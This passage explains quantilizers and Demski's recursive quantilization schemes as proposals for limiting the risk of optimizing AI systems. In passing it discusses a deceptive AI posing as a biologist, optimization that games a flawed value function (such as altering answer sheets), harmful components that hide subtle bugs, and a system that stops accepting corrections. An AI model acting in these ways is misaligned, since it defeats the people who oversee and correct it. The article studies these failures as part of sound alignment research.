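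*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N also comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another on average. But a small KL divergence does not imply a small risk. Suppose a system raises the probability of one output from one in a million to 1% and scales down all the others by the same factor. That output, which may be catastrophic, has become 10,000 times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 4.6 for a quantilizer with q = 1%. The quantilizer's limit prevents such an increase because it applies to every output separately.

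Jermyn's main practical objection is that quantilizing takes too many draws, about 100 to reach the top 1% and about a million to reach the top millionth. Jermyn expects developers to gain more by training a larger model for longer. A commenter suggested avoiding the repeated draws by training a second model on the selected outputs, but that model, like Carey's networks, would only approximate a quantilizer. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

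### Where a safe distribution comes from

The simplest choice of S makes all outcomes equally likely, as *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) does in its mathematical analysis of quantilizers. Then c is the share of outcomes that are catastrophic, so this choice gives no reason to think that catastrophes are rare. MIRI instead suggests weighting actions by how likely people are to take them.

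Nobody can write that distribution down, so Jermyn considers training a language model on human writing and asking it how a good person would carry out the task. The model might instead describe the plan of someone who only believes they are good. Asking how an unusually capable person would do it makes the plans more useful but more dangerous. With a small q, the quantilizer also searches among outputs the model rarely produces. Jermyn worries that these might include the plans of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

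A commenter replied that quantilizers were never meant to make such models safer, only to be safer than systems that do not start from a model of human behaviour, when the training data is safe and the task needs little selection. The commenter thought unsafe training data was a more serious problem than the safety lost through selection. In this reply the commenter concedes Jermyn's main point, since the quantilizer adds no safety to S and can only limit how much is lost.

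Checking that S is safe is difficult too. To be 95% confident that c is below 1 in 10,000, someone would need about 30,000 independent draws without a catastrophe. Carrying out the drawn actions would run the risk that the test is meant to measure. Inspecting the actions without carrying them out avoids this, but the inspectors then have to recognise a catastrophic plan by reading it.

A very accurate model of a person creates the opposite difficulty, because it may leave almost nothing to choose from. If the model gives one answer a 99.9% probability, a quantilizer with q = 1% must give that answer at least 90% of the time, however poorly V scores it, because the other answers make up at most a tenth of the 1% it samples from. One remedy is to vary the circumstances that the model assumes. It could predict what the person would do if the options came in a different order, if the room were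 slightly warmer, or if a random word had just come to mind. The reasoning is that people often miss a plan because it did not occur to them, not because they rejected it. But some changes make decisions worse, as when a warm room misleads someone deciding whether to take a coat outside. Combining predictions for many people also adds variety, but it brings in people whose judgement is worse.

S can also change in response to V. In the comments on *When to use quantilization*, readers discussed schools that judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. A school could hire at random from the teachers who score above some threshold. This works if only a limited amount of the teachers' measured performance is false. But if the teachers know about the threshold, they may all start teaching to the test, and the school would then be sampling from a different distribution than the one it thought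 was safe.

### A series of choices

The bound covers a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For example, suppose two drugs are harmless separately but deadly together. Under S, doctors prescribe each to 1% of patients, independently, so 1 patient in 10,000 gets both. One quantilizer with q = 1% chooses the first prescription, and another with the same q chooses the second. If V ranks each drug highest, every patient gets both. Each prescription is then 100 times as likely as under S, which is within the bound, but the deadly combination is 10,000 times as likely.

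The guarantee holds again if a single quantilizer chooses both prescriptions together, because S gives the pair a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the quantilizer can raise this to at most 1%. For a long task, this means ranking whole plans instead of single steps. An answer to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) points out that a hundred actions at the 99th percentile do not add up to a 99th-percentile plan. The answer adds that this may not be all bad, since a system meant to cure cancer has to do something people have not done before. Even so, the bound does not apply to the whole plan when its steps are chosen separately.

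Another solution is to assume that the total cost is the sum of the costs of the separate steps. The total expected cost is then at most 1/q times that of S, however many steps there are. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilization to decisions with many steps, and gives an efficient way to compute the resulting policy. This assumption does not help with the two drugs, because their harm comes entirely from the combination.

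### Who supplies the inputs

Someone has to write V or train a model to learn it, find an S under which catastrophes are rare, and choose q. Choosing q requires estimating c and deciding how much risk is acceptable. The theorem takes all of this as given, so if they underestimate c by a factor of ten, the real limit on the risk is ten times higher than they think. In Demski's recursive proposal, further quantilizers make these choices, and they need inputs of their own.

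## Recursive quantilization: from a stack of levels to a tree

Demski first proposed having quantilizers choose the inputs of other quantilizers in July 2018, after a conversation with Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher. Chan had described a strategy, which he mostly distrusted, of responding to each failed specification by moving up another level of learning to learn. Demski asked what would happen if designers kept moving up without limit. He called his own answer fairly hopeless but wanted to see how far it would go.

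### A stack of safe distributions

The sketch starts with a value function V that people have written down but do not fully trust. They expect V to be accurate on average over some safe distribution S, but they don't know which one, so the system has to learn S from their feedback. Learning S means searching for the hypothesis that best fits the feedback, and a search can exploit flaws in whatever guides it. Demski therefore uses a quantilizer for this search too. That quantilizer needs its own safe distribution, which another quantilizer has to find, and so on.

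Demski describes what the system looks for at the lowest three levels. The right-hand column applies his descriptions to the school that wants better reading scores.

| Level | What the system looks for | In the school |
|---|---|---|
| Object level | Plans that achieve high value | Tutoring pupils one to one |
| Meta 1 | Distributions containing only plans that V evaluates correctly | The plans that head teachers tend to propose |
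| Meta 2 | Distributions containing only distributions over plans that the meta 1 learner should evaluate correctly | A range of professions, each with the plans its members tend to propose |

The system begins with very broad beliefs about which distributions are safe, so at first it barely optimizes. It falls back on a programmed strategy of asking people questions, favouring those that would settle the most important ambiguities. To keep the stack manageable, it learns one safe distribution for all the meta-levels. Demski hopes this would capture something like the human sense of which ways of doing a task are not "fishy". His main worry is that people would struggle to judge distributions over distributions, let alone anything higher.

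Calling this structure a chain is an inference from the fact that the system learns only one of the quantilizer's inputs; Demski doesn't use the term for it. If each quantilizer gets only its S from the previous level, and gets it from one quantilizer there, every component has a single source. But the sketch doesn't specify how each level would get its scoring rule and its fraction q.

### One type of object for every level

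Each level of the 2018 stack uses a different kind of object: plans, then distributions over plans, then distributions over those distributions. This makes it awkward to use one learner throughout, because a rule for ranking plans cannot rank distributions. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski removes the difference by combining four things into one object, which he calls a "unified type for all arguments" (UTAA): a value function V, a safe distribution S, an optimization parameter q and an output o. The output is whatever the user ultimately wants, such as a plan or a piece of text. V scores UTAAs, and S is a distribution over UTAAs.

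A quantilizer in this model takes three UTAAs and returns one. Given A, B and C, it uses A's value function, B's safe distribution and C's fraction. Suppose B's safe distribution gives a probability of 5% to a UTAA called D, 15% to E and 80% to F. A's value function ranks D highest, then E, then F, and C's fraction is 10%. The top 10% consists of D's 5% and a third of E's 15%, so the quantilizer returns D or E with equal probability. If it returns E, the user can take E's output and stop, or E can supply a value function, a safe distribution or a fraction to the next quantilizer. E's value function may differ from A's, even though A's helped select E.

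The definition looks circular because V has to score objects that contain value functions, including V itself. A table of scores could not do this. It would be too big to store, as Demski says, and no collection of objects can include every way of scoring its own members, because there are always more ways than members. Demski therefore treats a UTAA as a compact specification, such as a program or a neural network, that can produce the four parts when called. A program can take any program's text as input, including its own.

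The starting UTAAs cannot come from a quantilizer, so the system draws them independently from a starting distribution. One quantilizer needs three of them. If quantilizers select those three as well, the number rises to nine. A tree with n levels of quantilizers needs 3ⁿ starting UTAAs, whereas a chain of any length needs only one starting element. For n = 5 the tree needs 243, and for n = 10 it needs 59,049.

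A UTAA's position in the tree determines its role. In a two-level tree, three of the nine starting UTAAs determine the final quantilizer's value function, three determine its safe distribution and three determine its fraction. One of the nine supplies the safe distribution from which another quantilizer selects the final safe distribution, as meta 2 does in the 2018 sketch. Another supplies the value function for judging value functions, which the sketch did not include. A five-level tree has 243 paths from the starting UTAAs to the final quantilizer. The original stack corresponds to the path that follows only safe distributions, with the other inputs fixed.

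The tree contains all the combinations a learner might need: value functions for choosing safe distributions, safe distributions for choosing value functions, and fractions for choosing either. Because all the quantilizers follow the same procedure and all the starting UTAAs come from the same distribution, Demski can treat what looks like an infinite number of separate learning problems as one process.

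### When another level changes nothing

Demski proposes adding levels until another one makes no difference. A distribution D over UTAAs is stationary if drawing three UTAAs independently from D and giving them to a quantilizer produces a result that also has distribution D. More quantilizing would then not change the probabilities, so the system can draw one UTAA from D and return its output.

The term "stationary distribution" comes from the theory of Markov chains. A Markov chain moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose a city has two bicycle stations. Each day, 10% of the bicycles at the northern station move to the southern one, and 20% of those at the southern station move north. The shares approach a stationary distribution of two-thirds north and one-third south, which stays the same from day to day although individual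 bicycles keep moving. Statisticians use this in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws samples by running a chain until running it longer would make little difference. Demski likens the search for a stationary distribution of UTAAs to building a hierarchy of learning to learn so large that enlarging it gains nothing. The difference, he says, is that "we have a markov tree instead of a chain."

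Mathematicians had already studied such trees. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay (2005), in *A survey of max-type recursive distributional equations*, define a map T that turns one probability distribution into another. One draws several values independently from a distribution μ and combines them with random noise by a fixed rule, and the result has distribution T(μ). In Demski's model, the values are the three UTAAs, the rule is quantilization, and the noise is the quantilizer's random choice within the top fraction. The distributions at successive levels are then μ, T(μ), T(T(μ)) and so on, and a stationary distribution is one for which T(μ) = μ.

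Aldous and Bandyopadhyay call the structure a recursive tree process and warn against confusing it with a branching Markov chain. In a recursive tree process, several sources combine to produce one result, while in a branching chain one parent passes something on to several offspring, as when a virus infects three people and mutates separately in each. Mach, Sturm and Swart (2018), in *A new characterization of endogeny*, describe a recursive tree process as a sort of Markov chain in which time has the structure of a tree. The distinction matters for oversight because a UTAA that comes out of a quantilizer has three immediate sources and may depend on how they interact, whereas each person's virus has a single line of ancestors, which forms an ordinary chain.

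### Mixing starting points

Suppose a Markov chain can start from either of two distributions, μ or ν, and the designers mix them, taking μ with probability a and ν otherwise. After any number of steps, the result is the same mixture of the two separate results:

T(aμ + (1 − a)ν) = aT(μ) + (1 − a)T(ν)

This property is linearity. It holds because each run of a chain has only one starting element, drawn from either μ or ν, so a run never combines elements from both. Knowing where each possible starting element leads is therefore enough to work out where any mixture of them leads.

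Demski uses an XOR gate to show why the same reasoning fails for trees. An XOR gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Let p be the share of 1s among the starting elements. With two independent draws, a 1 followed by a 0 and a 0 followed by a 1 each have probability p(1 − p), so the share of 1s after one level is 2p(1 − p). The next level applies this formula to the new share.

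| Starting share of 1s | After 1 level | After 2 levels | After 5 levels | After 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 29.5% | 49.96% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 43.6% |

Starting with all 0s or all 1s leads to all 0s, because the gate returns 0 whenever its inputs match. In a chain, an even mixture of these two starts would end at the average of their results, which is 0. In the tree, the share of 1s stays at 50%, because half of the pairs contain one 0 and one 1. These mixed pairs never occur in the two uniform starts, so the results of those starts give no information about mixed pairs.

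If both inputs are independent draws from aμ + (1 − a)ν, they both come from μ with probability a², both from ν with probability (1 − a)², and one from each with probability 2a(1 − a). These mixed pairs are the extra ones. A quantilizer has three inputs, so if they are drawn from an even mixture of two kinds of UTAA, all three are the same kind only a quarter of the time. For a tree with two levels and nine starting UTAAs, the chance that all nine are the same kind falls to 1 in 256. For five levels, the chance that all the starting UTAAs are the same kind is about 1 in 10⁷³.

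This effect requires independent draws. If both of the gate's inputs came from the same draw, they would always match and the result would always be 0. An even mixture would then end at 0, as the average of the two uniform starts does. Because both inputs would have the same source, the structure would be a chain. Demski's tree would also become a chain if each quantilizer took all three of its inputs from a single draw. Each UTAA would then choose its successor using its own value function, safe distribution and fraction, with no input from any other UTAA.

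Branching makes nonlinearity possible but does not guarantee it. If every UTAA's safe distribution contains only that UTAA, the quantilizer must return whichever UTAA supplied the safe distribution, whatever the other two inputs are. The shares of the different UTAAs then never change from level to level, so the process is as linear as a chain. For the process to be nonlinear, the inputs have to affect one another's consequences, as they do in the XOR gate.

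The table also shows that the XOR tree has two stationary distributions, all 0s and an even split. All 0s is less robust, because if even one in a thousand starting values is a 1, the share of 1s moves towards 50%. The average of the two distributions, with a 25% share of 1s, is not stationary, since the next level changes the share to 37.5%. In a Markov chain, any mixture of stationary distributions would also be stationary.

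Even when the shares have settled, an individual result may still depend on the starting elements. An XOR tree returns 1 exactly when an odd number of its starting elements are 1s, so changing any one of them reverses the answer, however many levels the tree has. The distribution at the final level remains an even split, but the answer the user receives is as sensitive to the starting elements as it would be after a single level.

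Aldous and Bandyopadhyay call a tree process endogenous if the random choices made within the tree fully determine its result, so that an infinitely distant start has no effect on it. The XOR tree with an even split is not endogenous, because its result is random even though it makes no random choices. They also proposed a test that runs the tree twice, with the same internal choices but separate starting elements, and checks whether the two results must agree in the long run. They proved that such agreement is equivalent to endogeny for processes with continuous rules, and Mach and colleagues showed that continuity is unnecessary. For Demski's model, the test would distinguish trees in which many levels of selection remove the influence of the starting draw from those in which only the overall percentages stabilize.

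### Uncertainty about the starting distribution

A stationary distribution is consistent with itself, but this is a weak requirement. A UTAA can contain any output, such as a plan to alter the answer sheets, and have a safe distribution that contains only that same UTAA. Every draw then returns this UTAA, so the quantilizer has nothing else to select and the distribution is stationary. Every possible output, good or bad, therefore has at least one such stationary distribution. Demski warns that there will be "lots of crazy fixed points" and that the designers cannot just take one and hope it is useful and benign.

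Demski proposes identifying stationary distributions by the starting distributions that lead to them, because nobody knows how to list the stationary distributions, while the possible starting distributions are clear. This covers every stationary distribution, since the process can always start in it. Each starting distribution also determines one stationary distribution, the one the process reaches if it runs long enough and settles. Demski can then express the designers' uncertainty about the right stationary distribution as uncertainty about the right starting distribution, and have the system learn from feedback by revising its beliefs about which starting distribution is right.

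Being uncertain about a single starting UTAA would be much simpler, and in a chain it would be enough. Suppose the designers think that two starting elements are equally likely to be the right one. They can choose between them with one coin toss, which is the same as drawing from an even mixture because the chain has only one starting element. In a tree, tossing one coin for all the starting elements gives a different result from tossing a coin for each. In the XOR case, one coin for the whole tree makes the starting elements either all 0s or all 1s, and the tree ends in 0 both times. Separate coins give an even split of 0s and 1s at every level. Both procedures give each starting element a 50% chance of being a 1, so these individual chances don't determine what the tree will do, and the system has to keep track of its uncertainty about whole distributions.

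The school shows how much this can matter with quantilizers. The designers are unsure whether to start with UTAAs of type A or type B, which have these inputs:

- **Type A** has a value function that ranks plans by the test marks they would produce. Its safe distribution contains only honest plans.
- **Type B** has a value function that ranks plans by what school inspectors would think of the teaching. Its safe distribution gives a 0.1% probability to altering the answer sheets.

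The value functions rank UTAAs by the plans they contain. Let q be 1% for both types. If all the starting UTAAs are of type A, the dishonest plan is not available to the first quantilizer. If they are all of type B, the plan is available, but the value function ranks it far below the cut-off. Starting with either type is safe at this level, and so is tossing a single coin to decide which type all the starting UTAAs will be.

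If the system tosses a coin for each UTAA, a quarter of the quantilizers will combine type A's value function with type B's safe distribution. These quantilizers rank the dishonest plan highest and choose it 10% of the time, the most the c/q bound permits. Across all the quantilizers at this level, the probability of choosing it is 2.5%. A designer who tested each type by itself would find nothing wrong with either.

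Using starting distributions as labels for stationary distributions also has a drawback. In the XOR tree, every starting share strictly between 0% and 100% leads to an even split, and only the two extremes lead to all 0s. If the designers consider every share equally likely, the extremes have zero probability, so the designers have effectively ruled out all 0s before receiving any feedback. A belief spread smoothly over the set of starts can thus give some stationary distributions no weight, even though the set includes all of them. Such a belief gives more weight to the stationary distributions that a wide range of starts lead to, whether or not these are good.

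Exploring different starting distributions also takes a lot of computation. Unless someone finds a better algorithm, Demski sees no way to evaluate one except to build a large tree, hope that it has converged and run it many times. If there were only 100 possible UTAAs, one could calculate their exact shares level by level, considering a million combinations of three inputs at each level. There are far too many possible programs for that.

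### Trees that never settle

Demski acknowledges that the process may not reach a stationary distribution. One reason is that it might keep moving to new UTAAs forever, for example by selecting a longer program at every level. He suggests that a limit on program size, or some other device, would solve this formally. A size limit leaves a finite number of UTAAs, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one stationary distribution exists, but not that the process will reach one.

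Three types of UTAA, here called rock, paper and scissors, are enough to show the gap. In this example, q is 50% for all three.

| Type | How its value function ranks the types | Its safe distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock, paper, scissors | Half rock, half paper |
| Paper | Paper, scissors, rock | Half paper, half scissors |
| Scissors | Scissors, rock, paper | Half scissors, half rock |

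Suppose a rock UTAA supplies the value function and a paper UTAA supplies the safe distribution. The candidates are paper and scissors. Rock's value function ranks paper higher, so the quantilizer returns paper. In all nine combinations, the quantilizer returns the winner of rock-paper-scissors between the two UTAAs, or the same type if they match.

Biologists use the same mathematics to describe a population in which two parents determine the type of their offspring. Ganikhodzhaev and Rozikov (2009), in *Quadratic Stochastic Operators*, survey how the shares of the types change over many generations. In the rock-paper-scissors case, an exact three-way split is stationary. From any other start that includes all three types, the shares never converge, and the population becomes almost all rock, then almost all paper, then almost all scissors, and then almost all rock again. A developer who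 stopped at one depth could get a quite different kind of UTAA from one who added a few more levels.

Averaging the distributions over all the levels so far does not always solve this problem. In a Markov chain with finitely many states, the running average always settles, even if the chain cycles forever. Stanislaw Ulam conjectured from numerical calculations that the same would be true of these two-parent processes, but Ganikhodzhaev and Rozikov report that Zakharevich disproved the conjecture. The rock-paper-scissors process is one counterexample. Its population spends longer and longer near each type before moving on, so the average never settles either. Neither limiting program size nor averaging over levels therefore ensures that every starting distribution settles, so Demski's mapping from starting distributions to stationary ones needs a further rule for those that don't.

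Some processes are guaranteed to converge to a single stationary distribution from any starting distribution. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay describe the usual way to prove this, which is to show that T is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two distributions brings them closer together by at least a fixed proportion. They consider this method less widely useful when the rule takes something like a maximum of its inputs. Quantilizers resemble that case, since a small shift in a ranking can change which candidates fall inside the top fraction.

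Ganikhodzhaev and Rozikov give a more concrete condition for processes with two inputs and m types. Convergence is certain if every pair of inputs gives every type a probability above 1/(2m). This means that more than half of the probability in every choice is spread evenly over all the types, regardless of the inputs. The condition is not necessary, so a more selective process may still converge. But a quantilizer with a q of 1% is very far from meeting it, because it never returns anything below its cut-off.

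A guarantee of this kind would also defeat the purpose of choosing a starting distribution. If every start led to the same result, no choice of start could prevent a bad one, and the designers would have to change the quantilization procedure itself. Demski needs a model that settles reliably but has several possible results, with the good ones reachable from starts that people can identify.

In their review of *Learning Normativity*, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman raise a related doubt. They write that a single level that can accept feedback about itself would depend heavily on its initial assumptions, and that nothing guarantees that all self-examining processes will reach the same conclusions about feedback and norms. They also find the quantilizer model too technical for the rest of the essay, which never defines "feedback" or "process", though they accept that a research agenda can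 leave such problems open. The mathematics of tree processes supports their doubt about convergence, because systems that apply the same procedure can converge to different results, or fail to converge, depending on the mixture of UTAAs they start with.

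## Quantilization combined with amplification and distillation

Demski published a revised model, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, on 2 December 2020. It gives people direct control over the first level, which the earlier model evaluated only by its later consequences. It also uses Christiano's cycle of amplification and distillation, so nobody has to run the whole tree.

### A judge and a proposer

The quantilizers in this model select question-answering systems (QASs) instead of UTAAs. A QAS does the same jobs as a UTAA, but people or quantilizers get each output by asking for it. A school could ask a QAS for a plan to raise its reading scores. The school could also ask for a safe distribution of QASs to choose from, or for a value function that scores QASs.

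Each quantilizer takes a value function V from one QAS, here called the judge, and a safe distribution S from another, here called the proposer. It then returns a QAS from the top fraction q of S, as ranked by V. This new QAS can answer the school's question or serve as a judge or proposer at the next level.

Demski leaves the choice of q open. The designers might fix q or ask a third QAS for it, as in the earlier model. With q fixed, each node of the tree has two branches, and producing one QAS from a ten-level tree takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 quantilizations. With three branches, it would take 29,524.

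The first level has no QASs to ask, so people supply both inputs. S₀ is a distribution over QASs that they consider safe, and V₀ is a rough value function, which might simply turn their explicit feedback into a score. The data behind V₀ would include many examples of people answering questions, which give the first QASs most of their general knowledge, and many examples of people labelling a QAS's code or reasoning steps as acceptable or bad.

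### Why the judge comes from a separate draw

The judge and the proposer come from separate draws, each produced by its own series of quantilizations. Demski separates them so that a QAS never evaluates itself, and its evaluator may notice mistakes that the QAS would miss.

In the school, 10% of the QASs at some level might regard altering the answer sheets as a fair way to raise scores. As proposers, they include cheating QASs in their safe distributions, and as judges, they rank those QASs highest. If every QAS judged its own proposals, 10% of the quantilizers would pair a proposer that offers cheating QASs with a judge that favours them. If the proposer and judge are drawn independently, only 1% do.

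The tree also has no permanent class of judges. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a later post, Demski considers a simpler design with two levels. First-level hypotheses predict data, and second-level hypotheses predict which first-level hypotheses are harmful. People label first-level hypotheses as harmful or harmless, but they cannot give feedback on second-level hypotheses, which may be harmful just as often. In the tree, every judge except V₀ and S₀ was once a candidate that another judge had to approve. People have to check V₀ and S₀ themselves.

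Separately drawn QASs can still make the same mistakes, because every branch of the tree starts from the same V₀ and S₀ and differs only in the quantilizers' random choices. Suppose there is a 10% chance that V₀ rewards cheating, and that every QAS selected with such a V₀ acquires the same flaw. Then there is a 10% chance that the judge and the proposer share the flaw, the same as if each QAS judged itself, and a larger tree does not reduce that chance.

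Drawing the proposer and judge independently also helps less as the distribution narrows. If one QAS has 90% of the probability, two independent draws both return it 81% of the time. In those cases the judge is a separate copy of the proposer and would make the same judgments.

*Learning Normativity* describes a shared flaw that would be harder to trace. Harmful UTAAs at the start could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs. Penalizing the harmful UTAAs in the final distribution would achieve nothing, because they would have disappeared by then. In the revised model, V₀ can mark down a QAS with suspicious code before it selects anything, which gives people a chance to stop it at the first level if V₀ can recognize what is wrong with it.

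### Training instead of growing the tree

The full tree is an ideal, as HCH is for Christiano. To approximate it, Demski replaces the person in the amplification step with a quantilizer:

```
V₀, S₀, q ← inputs from people
A₁ ← quantilize S₀ using V₀ and q
D₁ ← distil A₁

for n = 2, 3, 4, ...
    Aₙ ← the distribution of QASs that these steps produce:
        draw a judge J from Dₙ₋₁
        draw a proposer P from Dₙ₋₁, independently of J
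        ask J for a value function V
        ask P for a safe distribution S
        quantilize S using V and q
    Dₙ ← distil Aₙ
    stop if Dₙ is close enough to Dₙ₋₁
```

Aₙ is slow to sample from because each draw requires a quantilization. Dₙ is a faster, learned approximation of Aₙ. The last line gives one way to decide when another round would change nothing.

Distillation in Christiano's work trains one model to answer questions, whereas Demski's version must learn a distribution of QASs. If it produced a single QAS, that QAS would be both judge and proposer in the next round, and the independent draws would be pointless. Demski suggests using generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that another cannot tell from real ones. Such networks are prone to "mode collapse", producing only a few of the kinds of sample in their training data. This would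 make judges and proposers more alike than in the ideal tree.

Distillation saves work when the tree is deep. Suppose each round needs 10,000 QASs from Aₙ to train Dₙ. Twenty rounds then take 200,000 quantilizations, plus the work of training the twenty approximations. A full tree with twenty levels takes 1,048,575 quantilizations to produce a single QAS, and about 10 billion to produce 10,000. With ten levels, though, producing one QAS takes only 1,023 quantilizations with the full tree, compared with 100,000 with distillation. Each quantilization also takes a lot of work. If it compares 1,000 candidates, the twenty rounds involve 200 million evaluations, and evaluating a QAS may mean asking it many questions or inspecting its code.

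Demski writes that with perfect distillation the procedure would converge to the desired equilibrium. Perfect distillation would make Dₙ match the nth level of the tree, but the tree might never converge. The rock-paper-scissors example in the previous section also had a fixed q and took only V and S from the selected objects, so this procedure could cycle in the same way. Demski's claim therefore also requires that the tree converge to a good distribution from the inputs people give it.

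The procedure also assumes that people provide all their feedback before the first round. Demski expects real training to be more interactive, with people examining the QASs from each round and adding data about the problems they find. This creates a danger that a partly amplified system will stop responding to corrections.

### Comparison with human amplification

Demski does not see his scheme as excluding iterated amplification. Both leave difficult philosophical questions to a process of deliberation, so the designers do not have to settle them in advance. In iterated amplification, a person at every node chooses the subquestions and decides what to do with the answers. In Demski's scheme, a quantilizer makes the selection using a judge's value function and a proposer's safe distribution. People supply the first inputs and supervise the process, but they do not have to work out how to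 divide each problem.

An HCH tree can solve only problems that its human knows how to split up, although the human can ask for help with that too. Recursive quantilization starts by imitating how humans answer questions but can replace this with any method that the judges consider better. If people think HCH is the ideal way to reason, Demski expects his scheme to approximate HCH, and he would consider the scheme a failure if it could not. The scheme is still limited, because a quantilizer can select a better method only if the proposer's distribution contains one and the judge can recognise it.

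The two schemes also differ over concepts that no human understands. Demski uses Christiano's distinction between accessible information, which developers can probably train a model to report, and inaccessible information, which they probably cannot. A language model might predict the next sentence by estimating what the writer was really thinking, but developers have no way to train it to report that estimate. Training on vast amounts of text might also give the model useful concepts that have no human equivalent. According to Demski, a safe HCH could not use such concepts, because people must be able to understand every step. An unsafe system that did use them might therefore be more capable.

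As Demski understands it, Christiano proposes to fix this by learning the "human prior", which means predicting what people would conclude if they could absorb all that data. Demski says he doesn't really understand how this fits with HCH. A commenter on *Learning Normativity* offers an explanation. An HCH tree could check how well each claim predicts all the data, but it would have to go through the data again for every question. Learning the prior does this work once and reuses the result.

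Demski would instead train the QASs directly on large amounts of data, as developers train other large models. Judges would still have to reject any reasoning they could not verify as safe, so his scheme might exclude the same concepts. He argues that if this happened even after many rounds of improving the judges, no reasoning that people approve of could justify using those concepts, and no robustly aligned method could use them either. But one failed run would not prove that every approach of this kind must fail, because different starting inputs can lead to different results and distillation can lose good QASs.

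### Is it only advice to the human in HCH?

Some people told Demski that his scheme was just advice to the human in HCH. If designers can describe a better way of reasoning, they could tell Hugh, the human in Christiano's example, to use it, and HCH would improve without any quantilizers.

Demski replies that this is not quite true, because Hugh cannot safely follow all such advice. Hugh has to obey restrictions, such as a ban on simulating an unrestricted search through a large set of hypotheses. Nobody has yet worked out a full list of restrictions that would keep HCH safe without making it much less capable. Advice to use concepts Hugh cannot understand would also conflict with the requirement that people understand every step.

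Hugh and his copies could in principle carry out Demski's procedure by hand, since people with pointers can perform any computation. But they would be searching a huge space of QASs and running systems they did not understand, which the restrictions are meant to prevent. The two schemes therefore differ more in what their designers would consider safe to compute than in what they could compute. Demski allows a limited search and relies on the safe distribution, the value of q and the judges' inspections to control it.

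Demski also thinks that designers who noticed a systematic flaw in HCH's reasoning could not systematically correct it. A reader disagreed in the comments on *Learning Normativity*, arguing that HCH could take such corrections into account if each person had enough time, the tree was deep enough and ordinary language could express the necessary ideas. If the reader is right, advice could achieve more than Demski thinks, but the people in the tree would still have to understand it and apply it consistently.

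Demski accepts that keeping a human at every node plausibly makes a system better aligned with people and more willing to accept correction. In the same comments, he notes that HCH can be safer because it need not answer questions by searching for a high-scoring result. Such a search can find outputs that exploit flaws in a value function. Human nodes also help designers notice problems, because if a system trained by iterated amplification uses concepts that no person could follow, they have reason to doubt that it approximates HCH. The same discovery would be less informative in Demski's scheme, which is supposed to find better ways of reasoning than the human one.

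Humans have less control in practice than in the ideal case, because a model imitating the person makes most of the decisions during the training that Christiano and colleagues describe. The case for human nodes is strongest where people can divide a task well and check that the imitation divides it in the same way.

### Doubts about quantilizers as components

By the end of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski suspects that quantilizers are the wrong starting point. Apart from accumulated risk and value drift, he worries about how a system built from quantilizers would reason.

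The system has to rebuild its whole account of good reasoning at every step, using only the principles from the step before. Demski sees no guarantee that successive accounts will be consistent. For example, the QASs at one level might pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if a school's scores rise, and those at the next level might sell it for 40 pence with no new evidence. Anyone who could predict this change could sell them the ticket and buy it back for a certain profit of 20 pence. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski gives logical induction, a theory of reasoning under limited computing power, as an example of the progress he wants. That theory has a broad limit on how badly a learner can do, from which many other good properties follow, but recursive quantilization has no comparable result.

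A quantilizer also returns a single moderately optimized QAS, but a collection of partial experts might be more useful. The school might need expertise in teaching, budgeting and employment law. If 1% of the QASs in S are excellent at each subject, independently of the others, only one in a million is excellent at all three. Selecting such a QAS reliably would require a q of about one in a million, which makes the risk bound c/q 10,000 times weaker than it is with q = 1%. Choosing a separate expert for each subject would need much less selection, although the bound would not cover harm from combining their advice, as in the two-drug example. A single QAS could contain several experts, but the quantilizer would still score it as a whole and not help designers find or improve the parts.

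Demski's remaining complaint is that the scheme centres on optimization and leaves no clear place for world models, the system's beliefs about how the world works. If a new trial showed that a reading method had failed, a system with an explicit world model could revise its belief about that method and then reconsider its plans. In recursive quantilization, the trial becomes more data for the value functions, which may then give higher scores to different QASs. Each QAS may contain a world model, but the scheme does not specify how new information should change it.

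A later review, *value learning in the absence of ground truth* (February 2024), was more favourable. It compares recursive quantilization with two proposals for making decisions without a fixed set of correct values. In Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms's proposal, people settle on conventions, and in Richard Pettigrew's, a person weighs past, present and future values. The review considers Demski's scheme the most promising because it aims for improvement at every level and leaves room to add another level. That judgement depends on each level being better than the last, which Demski had not shown. The reviewer also found the model sketchy, was unsure how to turn it into code and planned a small experiment to compare the approaches.

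Demski seems to have moved on to other approaches to the same aims. In his ten-post sequence *Pointing at Normativity*, none of the seven posts listed after *Recursive Quantilizers II* has quantilizers in its title.

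## How feedback and uncertainty pass between levels

Demski kept the same aims after he lost interest in quantilizers. *Learning Normativity* lists nine criteria for a system that learns "normativity", his word for how one should behave. He compares such a system to a child learning a language, who has to tell mistakes from correct usage even though nobody can supply a flawless sample or a complete set of rules. He also used the criteria to assess his own UTAA model.

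| Criterion | What it requires | Demski's verdict on the UTAA model |
|---|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | The system can learn even though any piece of feedback may be wrong | Not addressed directly |
| Uncertain feedback | People can give feedback without claiming to be certain | Missing, but easy to add |
| Reinterpretable feedback | The system can revise its view of what feedback meant | A big failing |
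| No perfect loss function | The system does not rely on a flawless scoring rule at any level | Very largely met |
| Learning at all levels | The system can learn every rule, including its rules for learning | Very largely met |
| Between-level sharing | Lessons from one level carry over to others | Largely met |
| Process-level feedback | People can criticise how the system reached an answer | Largely met |
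| Whole-process feedback | No part of the system that can adapt is exempt from such criticism | Partly met |
| Learned generalization of process feedback | The system learns which kinds of reasoning are bad, not only which cases | Largely met |

### One mistaken label

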